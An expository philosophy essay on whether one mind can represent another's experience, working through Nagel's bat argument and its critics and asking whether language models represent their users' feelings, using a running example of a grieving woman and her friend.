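# Whether one mind can represent another's experience, and whether language models represent their users' feelings

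## What it means to represent someone else's experience

To represent someone else's experience is, roughly, to have an internal state that stands for what another person or animal is going through. Philosophers have argued about how far anyone can do this at least since 1974, when the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Now that people confide in chatbots, there is also the more practical question of whether the language models behind them represent what users feel, and whether this affects how the models treat those users. In both debates, the word "represent" can mean several different things.

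Suppose Ruth texts her friend Daniel, "I'm fine, just tired." Her mother died in the spring, and she has spent the evening grieving. Grief is the felt emotion, what Ruth feels. The expressed emotion is what her words show, which is something milder, tiredness and perhaps a wish to be left alone. Daniel, who cancelled dinner with her that afternoon, decides she is annoyed with him. Annoyance is the attributed emotion, what an observer takes her to feel.

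The same distinction arises when researchers label emotions in text. *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) used annotation experiments to test how label quality varies with point of view (the writer's, the reader's or the text's). *Lost in transmission?* (2022) compared writers' annotations of their own emotional texts with readers' annotations and found that the two groups rated and marked up the texts differently. Labels from readers therefore record attributed emotion, and a system could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the writers. To measure felt emotion, psychologists usually rely on the person's own report, and they call the match between that report and an observer's judgement empathic accuracy. But the report is only another expression, and Ruth would have reported being "tired" that evening.

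### Feelings and what they are like

Philosophers use the term "phenomenal character" for what an experience is like for whoever has it. Michael Tye's *Qualia* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone looking at paint samples, for whom seeing a bright turquoise patch differs in phenomenal character from seeing a dull brown one. Nagel applied the same idea to consciousness in general, holding that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Tye's list of states with phenomenal character includes perceptions and bodily sensations, but also emotions such as grief and moods such as calm or boredom. The term "affective state" covers emotions, moods and feelings.

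Some affective states include a judgement or belief as well as a feeling. Tye analyses being angry that burglars have broken into the house as a feeling combined with the judgement that they have done so. Ruth's grief likewise includes the belief that her mother is dead. Daniel can hold that belief as easily as she can, so any difficulty in representing her grief lies in representing the feeling.

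Psychologists often place affective states on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person feels, from drowsy to frantic. Calm, for example, is pleasant and low in arousal, while irritation is unpleasant and fairly high in arousal. Arousal differs from intensity. Grief can be intensely unpleasant and still leave a person barely able to get off the sofa. Fear and anger score about the same on both scales, so someone who knew only a person's two scores might not be able to tell which one the person felt.

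### Three conditions on representation

Many things are connected with Ruth's grief without representing it, such as her swollen eyes or the untouched food in the fridge. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science that help distinguish states that do represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information for some task, and the state can be wrong. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they define representation.

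"Information" has an exact sense here. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in finding out its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose Ruth is upset on half of all evenings, and that she texts Daniel "just tired" on 80 per cent of those evenings and on 20 per cent of the others. Before Daniel checks his phone, his uncertainty about whether she is upset is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If he finds "just tired", the chance that she is upset rises to 80 per cent, even though the words suggest she is fine. If he doesn't, it falls to 20 per cent. In both cases about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so checking removes about 0.28 bits.

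Carrying information is too common to count as representation. It is also symmetric. Ruth's mood carries as much information about her text message as the message does about her mood, but we wouldn't say that her mood represents the message. Requiring that the information be used rules out many of these cases. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. A visitor who navigates by the map uses the information about the streets, but nothing the visitor does depends on the ink, so the map does not represent the ink. A visitor who only mopped up spilled milk with the map would not be using it as a map.

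Philosophers agree less about how to handle error. The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists room for misrepresentation among the constraints that theorists widely accept, and Harding wants it because a model's misrepresentations are supposed to explain its failures. Yetman's account has no separate condition on error. A state counts as a representation if its information helps the system behave in a way that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and if the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. For another person's feelings, the possibility of error seems worth keeping as a condition. Daniel's belief that Ruth is annoyed is about Ruth even though it is mistaken, and that mistake is what an account of representation most needs to explain.

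A thermometer and a diary both loosely meet the three conditions, though in nearly opposite ways. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, describes an alcohol thermometer whose column stands at 3.5 centimetres when the air is at 10°C. If the glass has a small hole, some alcohol leaks out, and the column stands at the same height when the air is at 12°C. The height therefore carries only the information that either the glass is sound and it is 10°C, or the glass has a hole and it is warmer, which is true in both cases. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the general point that a representation, unlike information, can be false. The leaking thermometer's reading counts as wrong because the instrument's function is to show the temperature. A rock lying in the sun has no such function, even though its warmth also carries information about the temperature.

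The thermometer also needs someone else to use its reading. Ryder grants that one might say only the person looking at the thermometer represents anything. The Open Encyclopedia gives a clearer example in tree rings. An onlooker can count them to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A thermometer that switches a heater on and off is a better candidate for representation, because part of the system acts on the reading.

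Suppose that Ruth writes in her diary, "Slept badly, otherwise fine." The sentence means what it does because English speakers use those words that way, not because a physical law ties it to her state, as one ties the alcohol to the air. Philosophers call this derived meaning, in contrast to the original meaning that thoughts are supposed to have without anyone interpreting them. The sentence is false if she was not fine. The diary's weakness is that the information it carries about her depends on her honesty and on how well she knows her own mind. A diary full of polite fictions would have plenty of meaning but might tell a reader very little about her, at least until the reader learned which states those fictions tend to accompany.

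None of the three conditions mentions feeling or consciousness, and Yetman's standard cases of representation are unconscious, such as an animal's neural map of its surroundings. A system can therefore represent a feeling without feeling anything, though how much of the feeling that representation can capture remains an open question.

### Knowing that, knowing how it compares, knowing what it is like

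Suppose a mutual friend tells Daniel the next morning what Ruth's evening was really like, and he remembers the funeral. He now knows that she is grieving. His belief carries information about her, and it could have been wrong. He also acts on it, by ringing her and not mentioning dinner.

He may also know that grief is closer to loneliness than to irritation, that it tends to come in waves, that it can resemble depression but differs from it, and that an anniversary can bring it back. This is knowledge of how her state relates to other states, and a careful person can learn much of it from books and from listening.

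Nobody close to Daniel has ever died, so in one sense he does not know what Ruth's grief is like, and more reading might not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry makes the same point about fear: someone who had never been afraid could know "in a propositional manner" that another person was afraid without knowing how it felt. The best-known case in philosophy is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. On one reading, which Tye sets out, Mary knows the causes and effects of colour experiences and how they resemble and differ from one another, but still learns something when she first sees a red rose. Philosophers dispute what she gains. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains no new fact, only the abilities to recognise, imagine and remember red, and on their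 view Daniel lacks the corresponding abilities for grief.

A person can also know what a feeling is like without recognizing it in someone else. A widow might know grief very well and still read "I'm fine, just tired" and see only tiredness. Several of the philosophers whom the *Empathy* entry surveys hold that knowing what another person's feeling is like comes in degrees, depending on what the empathizer has been through and how similar the two people are. Daniel has perhaps lost a dog or been badly homesick, which may give him some understanding of grief.

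### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists draw a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. The *Empathy* entry counts a bare inference as cognitive empathy, such as concluding that a woman is sad because she has a diagnosis of depression and depressed people are generally sad. The entry also suggests that the name may be misleading, since most people take empathy to mean knowing from the inside how another person feels. That doubt seems fair, because much of cognitive empathy is knowing that someone is in a state, and may not include knowing how that state feels.

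There are several kinds of affective response, and they tend to occur together. In the entry's example, a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the other mourners' sadness (emotional contagion), imagine how the parents feel and share some of that feeling (empathy in the narrow sense), feel sorry for them (sympathy), and be upset at having to be there (personal distress). Only some of these responses are directed at the parents, and contagion can happen without the mourner noticing where the sadness came from.

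A person's emotional response to someone else need not match what the other person feels. The psychologist Martin Hoffman defined empathy to include an adult's sadness at watching a seriously ill child play happily, unaware of her illness. The adult's sadness fits the child's situation rather than her feelings. Sympathy may not need a matching feeling either, since a detached recognition that someone is suffering might be enough to prompt it. And people in the helping professions sometimes become so used to misery that empathy no longer moves them to concern. How well one person reads another, how much of the feeling they share, and whether they then want to help are separate questions.

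### Language models and the two questions

A language model is a program that predicts text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers use. Developers first train the model on a large body of mostly human writing, and then train it further to answer as an assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. The researchers compare the assistant to a character whom the model is writing. They also explain why a model might represent emotion. A frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different next sentences, so a model will probably predict the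 sentence better if it keeps track of the frustration. They report finding internal representations of emotion concepts, and they stress that these do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

What a user types is to the model roughly what Ruth's diary is to a reader, and the model's activations are more like the column of alcohol. Machine-learning engineers often call any activation a "representation", as Harding points out, but an activation must meet all three conditions to count as one. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property such as sadness off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Harding proposes testing for use by erasing the information from the activation and checking whether the model gets worse at its task, and testing for error by correcting what the activation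 encodes and checking whether the model's mistake goes away.

The first question is whether any creature or system can represent what another's experience is like. The second is whether language models represent what their users feel. If they do, we can also ask whether that representation supports care, meaning attention to a person's good for that person's sake, or only an imitation of care.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Even if nobody can know what an experience is like without having had something close to it, a model could still have a state that varies with whether the user is grieving, shapes its reply and is sometimes mistaken. It would then represent that the user is grieving, much as Daniel does on the morning after. And if Daniel can imagine something like Ruth's grief by starting from smaller losses he has felt himself, it wouldn't follow that a system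 that has felt no losses could do the same. Experiments on models can't settle the philosophical question either. Such understanding could be possible even if a model misread every user, and a model that read every user correctly might have learned only which feelings go with which words and situations, which Daniel could learn from books.

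## Nagel's bat and the limits of imagination

Daniel has never lost anyone close to him, but he and Ruth are both human, and he can start from smaller losses of his own when he tries to imagine her grief. We have much less to start from when we try to imagine the experience of a bat, the case Nagel (1974) chose in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. In the preface to a fiftieth-anniversary edition of the essay, Nagel (2024) recalls that bats nested in the woodwork of his house in the Pennsylvania countryside, and that occasionally one got lost at dusk and ended up indoors with him. He found these encounters alarming and supposes that the bat did too.

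Other philosophers had used the wording before Nagel. B. A. Farrell asked what it would be like to be a bat in a 1950 paper called "Experience", but drew almost the opposite conclusion. According to Davies (2001), in *Thomas Nagel and Consciousness*, Farrell seems to have seen no distinction between experience and behaviour, and he likened the notion of experience to a belief in witchcraft in a society that is starting to give up such beliefs. In 1971 Timothy Sprigge proposed that the essential condition of consciousness is that there is "something it is like to be" the creature. Nagel credits both, and says that when he wrote his essay he had not read Sprigge and had forgotten Farrell.

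### The argument in steps

The essay is about the mind-body problem, the problem of how conscious experience relates to the brain. Nagel's opponents were reductionists, who hoped to explain experience in physical or functional terms, much as physicists had explained lightning as an electrical discharge. The part of Nagel's argument that concerns the bat goes roughly like this:

1. An organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. The word "like" does not ask for a comparison here. The question is how things are for the bat, and not what in human life they resemble.

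2. Bats have experience. Nagel assumes this, on the ground that bats are mammals and that nobody has more reason to doubt it of them than of mice or whales. He avoids wasps and flounders because people become less confident about experience as they move further from their own branch of the evolutionary tree.

3. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. A bat gives out rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain matches them with the returning echoes, so that it can tell distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as a person can by sight. No human sense works in this way, and there is no reason to suppose that sonar is like anything a human being can experience or imagine.

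4. People imagine with material from their own experience. A man can try to picture himself with webbed arms, flying about at dusk and catching insects in his mouth, nearly blind, finding his way by echoes, and hanging upside down in an attic all day. If he succeeds, he learns what it would be like for him to behave as a bat behaves. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

5. Altering the material does not help. He cannot get to the bat's experience by adding to his own, by subtracting from it, or by some mixture of the two. Even if he were going to turn into a bat by slow degrees, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine the later stages.

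6. People can therefore form only a schematic conception of what it is like to be a bat. They can work out general types of experience from the animal's anatomy and behaviour. Sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But each of these experiences also has a specific character, which people cannot conceive.

7. There are therefore facts that human beings cannot state or comprehend, although they can have good reason to believe that such facts exist.

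Nagel expects people to resist the last step, and he answers them by imagining Martians, meaning any intelligent beings totally different from us, who study humans. They might find that they could ascribe only very general types of mental state to us, perhaps perception and appetite, perhaps not even those. If they concluded that there is nothing more precise that it is like to be human, they would be wrong, as we know from our own experience. Someone who concludes the same about bats makes the same mistake.

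His other comparison is with transfinite numbers, the infinite numbers that the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century. Nagel writes that they would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before then. This supports only the claim that there are facts nobody has the concepts for yet. He relies on the bats and the Martians for his stronger claim, that the structure of the human mind may permanently rule out some concepts.

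The argument depends mainly on its fourth and fifth steps. Nagel supports the fourth with the example of the webbed arms, which is a good one because people do make the mistake it illustrates. He gives much less argument for the fifth, and he partly retracts it in a footnote. Blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking with their mouths or tapping a cane, and he suggests that someone who knew what that was like might by extension imagine roughly what a bat's far more refined sonar is like. But extending a human experience is one of the modifications he has just said are inadequate. The two passages are consistent if the fifth step means that modifying one's own experience might produce something close to the bat's, but not its specific character.

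The sixth step is also conditional. Nagel claims that if the idea of what it is like to be a bat involves extrapolating from our own case, then nobody can complete the extrapolation. This leaves room for another method, and he ends the essay by proposing one, an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to creatures unable to have them. B. R. Tilghman later objected that the question about the bat has no clear sense, which would stop the argument at its first step.

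### A point of view that others can share

Nagel thinks people can often take up a point of view other than their own. The point of view he means is a type that many individuals can share, so he is not raising the old worry that every mind is shut off from every other. One person can correctly say what another's experience is like, and in that sense facts about experience are "perfectly objective". But the speaker must be similar enough to the other person to understand the description from the inside as well as the outside. Daniel has been tired, so if Ruth had felt tired, he could have understood perfectly well what that was like for her. But she felt grief, which he has less basis for understanding.

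Nagel thinks the subjective character of experience can be inaccessible even between two humans. His example is a person who has been deaf and blind from birth. He says that he has no access to the subjective character of that person's experience, and that the person presumably has none to his, though each can still believe that there is something it is like to be the other. He adds that understanding is only partial even between ordinary people. He places other persons and other species on a continuum of distance from oneself, and thinks a lesser degree of understanding may still be possible for those furthest away.

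Commentators disagree about how seriously to take that continuum. Davies discusses an objection by H. O. Mounce, who thought "what it is like" was a poor choice of phrase because people associate it with differences of degree, which some effort might bridge. Mounce thought the bat differs from us in kind, so no effort would help. That reading fits Nagel's passages about facts beyond human concepts, but it fits less well with his footnote about blind people's sonar, where he calls the imagination "remarkably flexible". Nagel seems to think that a bat's experience is far from ours but not wholly beyond our imagination, and to expect a more complete barrier with some extraterrestrial life, whose experience people might be unable to describe even in the most general terms.

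### Two ways of imagining

In another footnote Nagel explains what he takes imagining to involve. To imagine something *perceptually*, a person gets into a conscious state resembling the one he would be in if he perceived it. To imagine something *sympathetically*, he gets into a conscious state resembling the thing itself. The second method works only for mental states, whether one's own or someone else's. (Nagel mentions symbolic imagination as well, but does not try to explain it.)

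Langland-Hassan, in *Imagining Experiences*, illustrates the difference with a toaster. We can imagine a toaster perceptually, by picturing one, but not sympathetically, because no state of mind resembles a toaster in the right way. We can, however, sympathetically imagine seeing a toaster. Similarly, Daniel can picture Ruth sitting on her sofa with swollen eyes, or he can try to feel something like what she feels. Picturing a bat as it swoops after a moth is easy, but imagining its experience sympathetically would mean getting into a state that resembles perceiving the moth by sonar, and human beings may have no such state. The man who imagines himself with webbed arms also uses sympathetic imagination, but he imagines the experiences of a man with webbed arms, not those of a bat.

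Nagel introduced the distinction for a different purpose, to explain why it seems that a pain could occur without its corresponding brain state, or the brain state without the pain, even if the two are necessarily connected. People imagine the pain sympathetically and the absence of the brain state perceptually. Because these acts of imagination are independent, people can do both at once, and they then seem to be imagining a pain without a brain state. He also thought the distinction explained solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Someone who treats sympathetic imagination as perceptual will find it impossible to imagine any experience other than their own.

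Doggett and Stoljar, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, doubt that this explanation works. On one reading, it says that nobody can combine the two kinds of imagining in a single act, so people only seem to imagine a mind without its brain state. But then nobody could imagine the physical and mental facts both being just as they are, which is easy to do. They also point out that some of the relevant imagining does not involve sympathy. The philosopher's zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person but has no consciousness. People can imagine a zombie without imagining what its inner life is like, just as they can imagine being blind without picturing darkness.

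Langland-Hassan goes further and argues that Nagel's distinction between perceptual and sympathetic imagination fails. Someone who forms a mental image of a beach ball is in a state resembling the one he would be in if he saw a beach ball. By Nagel's definition, he is perceptually imagining the ball. But because his state also resembles the experience of seeing the ball, he meets Nagel's definition of sympathetically imagining that experience. This makes it doubtful that sympathetic imagination is a special way of finding out what experiences are like.

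This makes little difference in the bat's case. On Langland-Hassan's account, people cannot imagine a bat's experience of a moth because they cannot form the right sonar imagery, which both kinds of imagining require. It might make more difference in Ruth's case. The collapse is clearest for experiences that are perceptions of something. Langland-Hassan extends it to pain by treating pain as a perception of one's own body. Grief would need a similar treatment, but it is not obvious what a grieving person would be perceiving.

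### Three claims about the bat

In 1974 Nagel argued that people cannot imagine what a bat's experience is like. Readers have also taken his example to show that people can know nothing about that experience, and that physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, is false. Nagel made neither of these further claims.

Nagel holds that people cannot imagine a bat's experience, in the sense that they cannot conceive its specific character. He allows that someone who can take up the bat's point of view roughly or partially may be able to form a rough or partial conception of its experience. In *Feeling Like a Bat*, Marchesini attributes to him the view that humans cannot subjectively experience what a bat experiences. Nagel would surely agree, but his argument is about what people can conceive, and someone can conceive of an experience without having it.

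Nagel accepts that people can know something about what it is like to be a bat, including the general types of experience in the sixth step. McGinn, in *On "What is it like to be a Bat?"*, remarks that we know what it is like to be a bat in many respects, and that Nagel's essay is really about whether people who cannot echolocate can grasp the concept of echolocation experiences. In the footnote on blind people, Nagel writes that one has to take up the bat's point of view even to form a conception of what it is like to be a bat, and so certainly to know it. He says there that his point is not that we cannot know it.

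The misreading has persisted nonetheless, and Nagel protested against it fifty years later. In 1973 and 1974 he had long conversations with Donald Griffin, who had helped discover bat sonar and later campaigned for the scientific study of animal consciousness. In a précis of her biography of Griffin, Ristau (2024) lists the "inhibiting assumptions" he considered, including prejudice against lower animals and Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science. Nagel replied that Ristau had seriously misrepresented him, because he had never denied that people could have some knowledge of a bat's experience. He granted that biological differences limit how full such knowledge can be. But he said that the discoveries she described, by Griffin and others, about the experiences of bats were just the sort of result he had envisioned when he proposed an objective phenomenology.

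Nagel had made the misreading easier. In his preface of the same year, he describes what it was like for the bat as something that "we didn't and couldn't know", which, taken alone, sounds much like the view he disowned. The two statements are consistent if only the specific character of the bat's experience is unknowable, while many things about that experience can be studied. A person might know that a bat's sonar distinguishes two textures, and that the bat is afraid, without knowing what either is like for the bat.

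Nagel wrote in 1974 that it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false. He objected that nobody yet understands how it could be true. He compared the physicalist to an early Greek philosopher who announced that matter is energy. The philosopher would have been right, but would have had no idea what made the statement true. A person can have evidence for something he does not understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If he knows that the safe stayed shut, he has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but he cannot say how it changed. Nagel thought people might similarly have evidence that sensations are physical processes without understanding how they could be.

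His later views are more definite. Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, argues that the apparent contingency of the link between mind and body must be an illusion, but he rejects the usual reductionist explanation of it. In the second essay of the anniversary edition, he holds that every attempt to reduce the mental to the physical fails. He suspects that the two are inseparable aspects of one thing, for which we do not yet have a concept. But he argues there mainly from the conceivability of zombies, not from the difficulty of imagining a bat.

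### From the bat to reduction

In his 1974 essay, Nagel connects the bat with reduction, and philosophers have examined this step most closely. He argues that when scientists reduce something, they leave behind the way it appears to creatures like themselves. A Martian without sight could never know what lightning looks like, but could understand it as a physical event as well as any human. Nagel thinks this approach fails for experience, because if what an experience is like can be fully understood only from one point of view, then moving away from that point of view means moving away from the experience itself.

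Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, shows that this argument needs more than the example of the bat. The bat illustrates the claim that some creatures are too different from others to understand what their experiences are like. But the sightless Martian likewise can't understand what lightning looks like, and Nagel accepts that lightning reduces to something physical. To reach a different conclusion about experience, he needs the further premise, which he accepts, that what an experience is like is essential to it, whereas the look of lightning is not essential to lightning. This premise is as plausible for a person's own toothache as for a bat's sonar, and anyone who accepts it has most of the argument without considering bats.

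Sundström also finds a second argument in the essay, which Nagel sketches in a few lines and does not separate from the first. Nagel asks how a Martian, or a human physiologist, could observe his experiences by looking into his brain. When he looks at the Mona Lisa, his experience has a quality that the physiologist will find no trace of. The observer's similarity to Nagel makes no difference here, since the physiologist is no better off than the Martian. This is in tension with Nagel's insistence that privacy is not the issue, and some commentators have concluded that he is committed to experience being private after all. Sundström thinks this is not clear, and that the physicalist has a simple reply in any case. A brain state that represents the Mona Lisa need not look like her, just as a page of text about pink pigs need not be pink.

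Sundström's reply to the argument from different creatures is more ambitious. He suggests that what an experience is like depends wholly on what it is an experience *of*. Seeing green differs from seeing yellow because the colours differ. If so, biologists who learned everything a bat's experiences represent would have all the material anyone could have for understanding what it is like to be a bat. They still could not project themselves into the bat's life, but Sundström regards this as a practical shortcoming, like people's inability to run as leopards do, which does not stop them from completely describing how leopards run.

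The suggestion is plausible for colours, but less plausible for other experiences. Seeing that a coin is round is unlike feeling that it is round. Sundström answers that these are not experiences of exactly the same things, because sight also presents colours and touch also presents pressure. He would need a similar answer to explain how a bat's experience of a moth's size and texture through sonar differs from a person's experience of seeing them. Perhaps there is one, but someone who had read the full list of what the bat detects could still wonder how it seems to the bat. Moods are harder still, because it is difficult to say what boredom is an experience of.

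Sundström thinks physicalists respond less convincingly to the further premise that there is something it is like to have an experience at all. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess remarkably well what is there. They detect light, movement or shape without there being anything it is like for them to do so. Detecting or representing something therefore cannot be enough to make an experience.

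### A bat wonders about humans

In *What is it like to be a Human?*, McGinn reverses Nagel's case by imagining an intelligent bat, Tim Nigel, who hears only one pitch, that of his own shrieks and their echoes. Humans hear many pitches and enjoy music. Nigel has some inkling of human hearing, because he can hear too, but he decides that he cannot fully know what it is like. He also argues in a paper that human experiences are not physical states, because he can learn everything about the human brain without sharing human experience.

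McGinn uses the story to restate Nagel's argument without talk of points of view. In this version, concepts of experience depend on "self-acquaintance", meaning that a person must have had a type of experience to have the concept of it. Concepts of brain states do not depend on this, so experiences have a property that brain states lack. By Leibniz's law, which holds that identical things share all their properties, experiences therefore cannot be brain states.

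This makes the argument clearer and also easier to attack. The property in question belongs primarily to concepts. People often have two concepts of one thing, acquired in different ways, as the sighted person and the Martian do with lightning, so a difference between the concepts does not by itself show that there are two things. Sundström found the same gap, and the premise about what is essential to experience would again have to fill it. Tim Nigel also goes further than his namesake Nagel did in 1974, since he rejects materialism outright.

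The reversed case shows that Nagel's argument is not only about human beings. He writes of facts beyond the reach of human concepts, but Martians and bats have the same trouble understanding our experience. Sundström's general version of the claim is that for every type of experience, some actual or possible creatures are too different from the one having it to understand what it is like. It does not follow that only the creature having an experience can understand it. Another bat, if it could think about the question, should be able to understand what the first bat's sonar is like.

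It is less clear what makes an observer similar enough. Nagel mostly writes as if it depends on how a creature is built. McGinn thinks it depends on what the creature has experienced, and he extends the point beyond the senses by asking how anyone who had never been angry could fully know what anger is. The two tests can give different answers. A person deaf and blind from birth may be built like other people in most respects, but has never seen or heard anything and so would fail McGinn's test for sight and hearing. A Martian that had once experienced red would pass his test for red, however strange its body.

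McGinn's test also depends on how finely one divides experiences into types. Daniel has been sad, so if the type is sadness, he has the concept he needs to understand Ruth. If the type is grief for a parent, he does not. If it is grief for this mother after these particular years, only Ruth has the concept, and the type is just the single private point of view that Nagel said he was not talking about. Nagel avoids this result by allowing for partial understanding, because Daniel's sadness can then help him understand Ruth's grief without being the same as it. But this also means that Daniel's difficulty with Ruth may differ only in degree from his difficulty with a bat.

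## The aardvark objection to asking "what is it like?"

Nagel and most of his critics assume there is something to find out about the bat, even if people can't find it out. A few philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein doubt this. They think "What is it like to be a bat?" seems deep because it resembles questions people ask every day, but that it may have no definite meaning.

### The alligator's question

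*What is it Like to be an Aardvark?* (Tilghman, 1991) begins with a fable in the style of Kipling. A young alligator is rummaging in a trunk in the lumber room when he finds a photograph of his father in an aardvark uniform, standing next to a large ant hill. He rushes to his father, says he never knew his father had been an aardvark, and asks what it is like to be one.

No alligator can be an aardvark for a few years and then stop, so an alligator cannot tell his son what it is like to be one. The young alligator thinks that having been an aardvark is like having been in the army. A father who had been a soldier could tell his son about the food, the boredom and the friends he made.

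This suggests that "What is it like to be an X?" makes clear sense when X is a role or circumstance that someone has lived in and can describe. This is a reconstruction from the fable, but two of Tilghman's notes support it. In one, he allows that the question can have depth when it concerns a man's responsibilities, skill and judgement, or his willingness to face danger. In the other, he mentions an announcement for a meeting on racial problems that included the question of what it is like to be a black student on a mostly white campus.

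A civilian can enlist and find out what it is like to be a soldier, but a white student can't find out firsthand what it is like to be a black student. The question about the student still makes sense, because black students can answer it and other people can learn from what they say. So the questioner need not be able to take up the role. If the test is whether anyone can answer the question, the bat fails it, but that may show only that nobody can answer, not that the question makes no sense. If a soldier came home and refused to talk about the war, his son's question would go unanswered but would still make sense.

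Nagel could also accept the fable, because his man with webbed arms is much like an alligator in an aardvark uniform. The man learns only what it would be like for him to live as a bat does. Nagel and Tilghman disagree about whether there is anything more to learn.

### The aroma of coffee

Nagel wrote that we know what it is like to be us, although we lack the vocabulary to describe it adequately. In another note, Tilghman responds by quoting Wittgenstein's challenge to describe the aroma of coffee. If we can't, Wittgenstein asks, is it because we lack the words, and "for what are words lacking?" Tilghman thinks our inability to describe what red looks like is not a failure either, because there is nothing that we lack the words for. He distinguishes this from the view that red is an ultimate simple quality which people can know only by acquaintance, since on that view there would still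 be something that words could not convey. He thinks our language has no place for the question.

People do describe the smell of coffee as nutty or burnt, but these comparisons wouldn't help someone who had never smelled anything. Tilghman may be right that nobody has any idea what a better description would look like, but it doesn't follow that a person without a sense of smell is missing nothing.

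Tilghman says that some of his criticism of the "subjective character of experiences" repeats objections by Norman Malcolm, a former student of Wittgenstein. Malcolm made them in *Consciousness and Causality* (1984), a book in which he debates the materialist D. M. Armstrong. Tilghman also credits Malcolm with exposing the confusions in the idea that psychological concepts can be analyzed causally.

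Tilghman describes another of Wittgenstein's remarks as especially relevant: "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." Wittgenstein adds that he is not of the *opinion* that the other man has a soul. Suppose a neighbour finds Ruth crying on the stairs. The neighbour sits down beside her without forming a theory that an inner state lies behind the tears. One could use this against Nagel by arguing that people never recognise suffering by reaching something private behind it, so they lose nothing when they can't do this with a bat. This argument is again a reconstruction, and it is more convincing for people than for bats, because few of us have settled ways of responding to a bat.

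### What Hacker thinks the question asks

P. M. S. Hacker, a Wittgenstein scholar at Oxford, developed a more detailed objection in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* (2002). He starts from Nagel's definition of a conscious creature and a matching definition that later writers use, which says that an experience is conscious if and only if there is something it is like for its subject to have it. Many philosophers call this "something" a quale (plural *qualia*). Hacker thinks that qualia are figments of the philosophical imagination and that both definitions misuse an ordinary question.

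The ordinary question is "What was it like for you to V?", where V is a verb for some experience, such as climbing a mountain or hearing an opera. Hacker thinks this question is about the person's attitude to the experience at the time, and he agrees with Nagel that it is not usually a request for a comparison. The answer might be that it was delightful, frightening or rather dull. Someone who can see again after years of blindness might say that it feels wonderful, or very strange. If so, there is a way it feels to that person to see, which is how the person finds it.

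Hacker objects when philosophers extend this to every experience. Suppose someone walking down the street sees a lamp post and then a postbox. These are different experiences because they are of different things. But Hacker says seeing the postbox does not feel different from seeing the lamp post. It does not feel the same either, because neither sight produces any reaction. He thinks pain is an exception, since pains are unpleasant by definition and there is always an answer to how a pain felt.

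Even when two experiences have a feel in this sense, the feel may not distinguish them. Someone who smells roses and then lilac may find both delightful. If "delightful" describes how each experience felt, the two experiences felt the same, although roses and lilac smell quite different. Hacker replies that the smells are what the person experiences, not qualities of the experience of smelling.

Hacker's opponents will probably say that by "what it is like" they meant exactly the difference between the two smells, and that he has restricted the phrase to a person's likes and dislikes. The difference is also harder to assign to the flowers than he suggests. Coriander tastes of soap to some people but not to others. Two men, one from each group, might dislike the same leaf equally, yet it would taste different to them. Hacker could say that the leaf tastes soapy to only one of them, but how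 a leaf tastes *to someone* is close to what Nagel meant by what an experience is like for its subject.

Hacker expects the complaint that he has missed what people mean. He considers the philosopher David Chalmers's question of why seeing red is "like this, rather than like that". Wittgenstein had noticed the same temptation to say "I see red *thus*" or "I feel sorrow *thus*". Hacker thinks "this" and "thus" mean something here only if the speaker can point to an example. A speaker can hold up a red card and say that the apple looks that colour, but someone who tries to point inwardly at the experience says no more than "this is this". With the card as an example, Hacker thinks Chalmers's question has a trivial answer, because seeing red is seeing that colour, and that colour is what we call red.

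This works best for colours, because two people can look at the same card. Ruth can't show Daniel her sorrow that way, though she could describe her evening or play him a piece of music that came close, and these might serve as examples of a sort. But Hacker's argument shows at most that she can't *tell* anyone anything by pointing inwards, and she might still notice that tonight's sorrow was unlike last week's.

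### Why "for a bat to be a bat" may be malformed

One of Hacker's two objections to the wording of the definitions concerns the word "like". If Ruth climbs a mountain and someone asks what it was like, she can answer that it was wonderful, but not that it was *like* wonderful. Hacker concludes that we may say, rather clumsily, that there is something it *was* for her to climb the mountain, namely wonderful. We may also say that there is something climbing is like if we are making a comparison, such as that climbing is like dancing. But he regards "there is something it is like for her to climb" as ungrammatical, because it mixes the form of a comparison with a request for her attitude.

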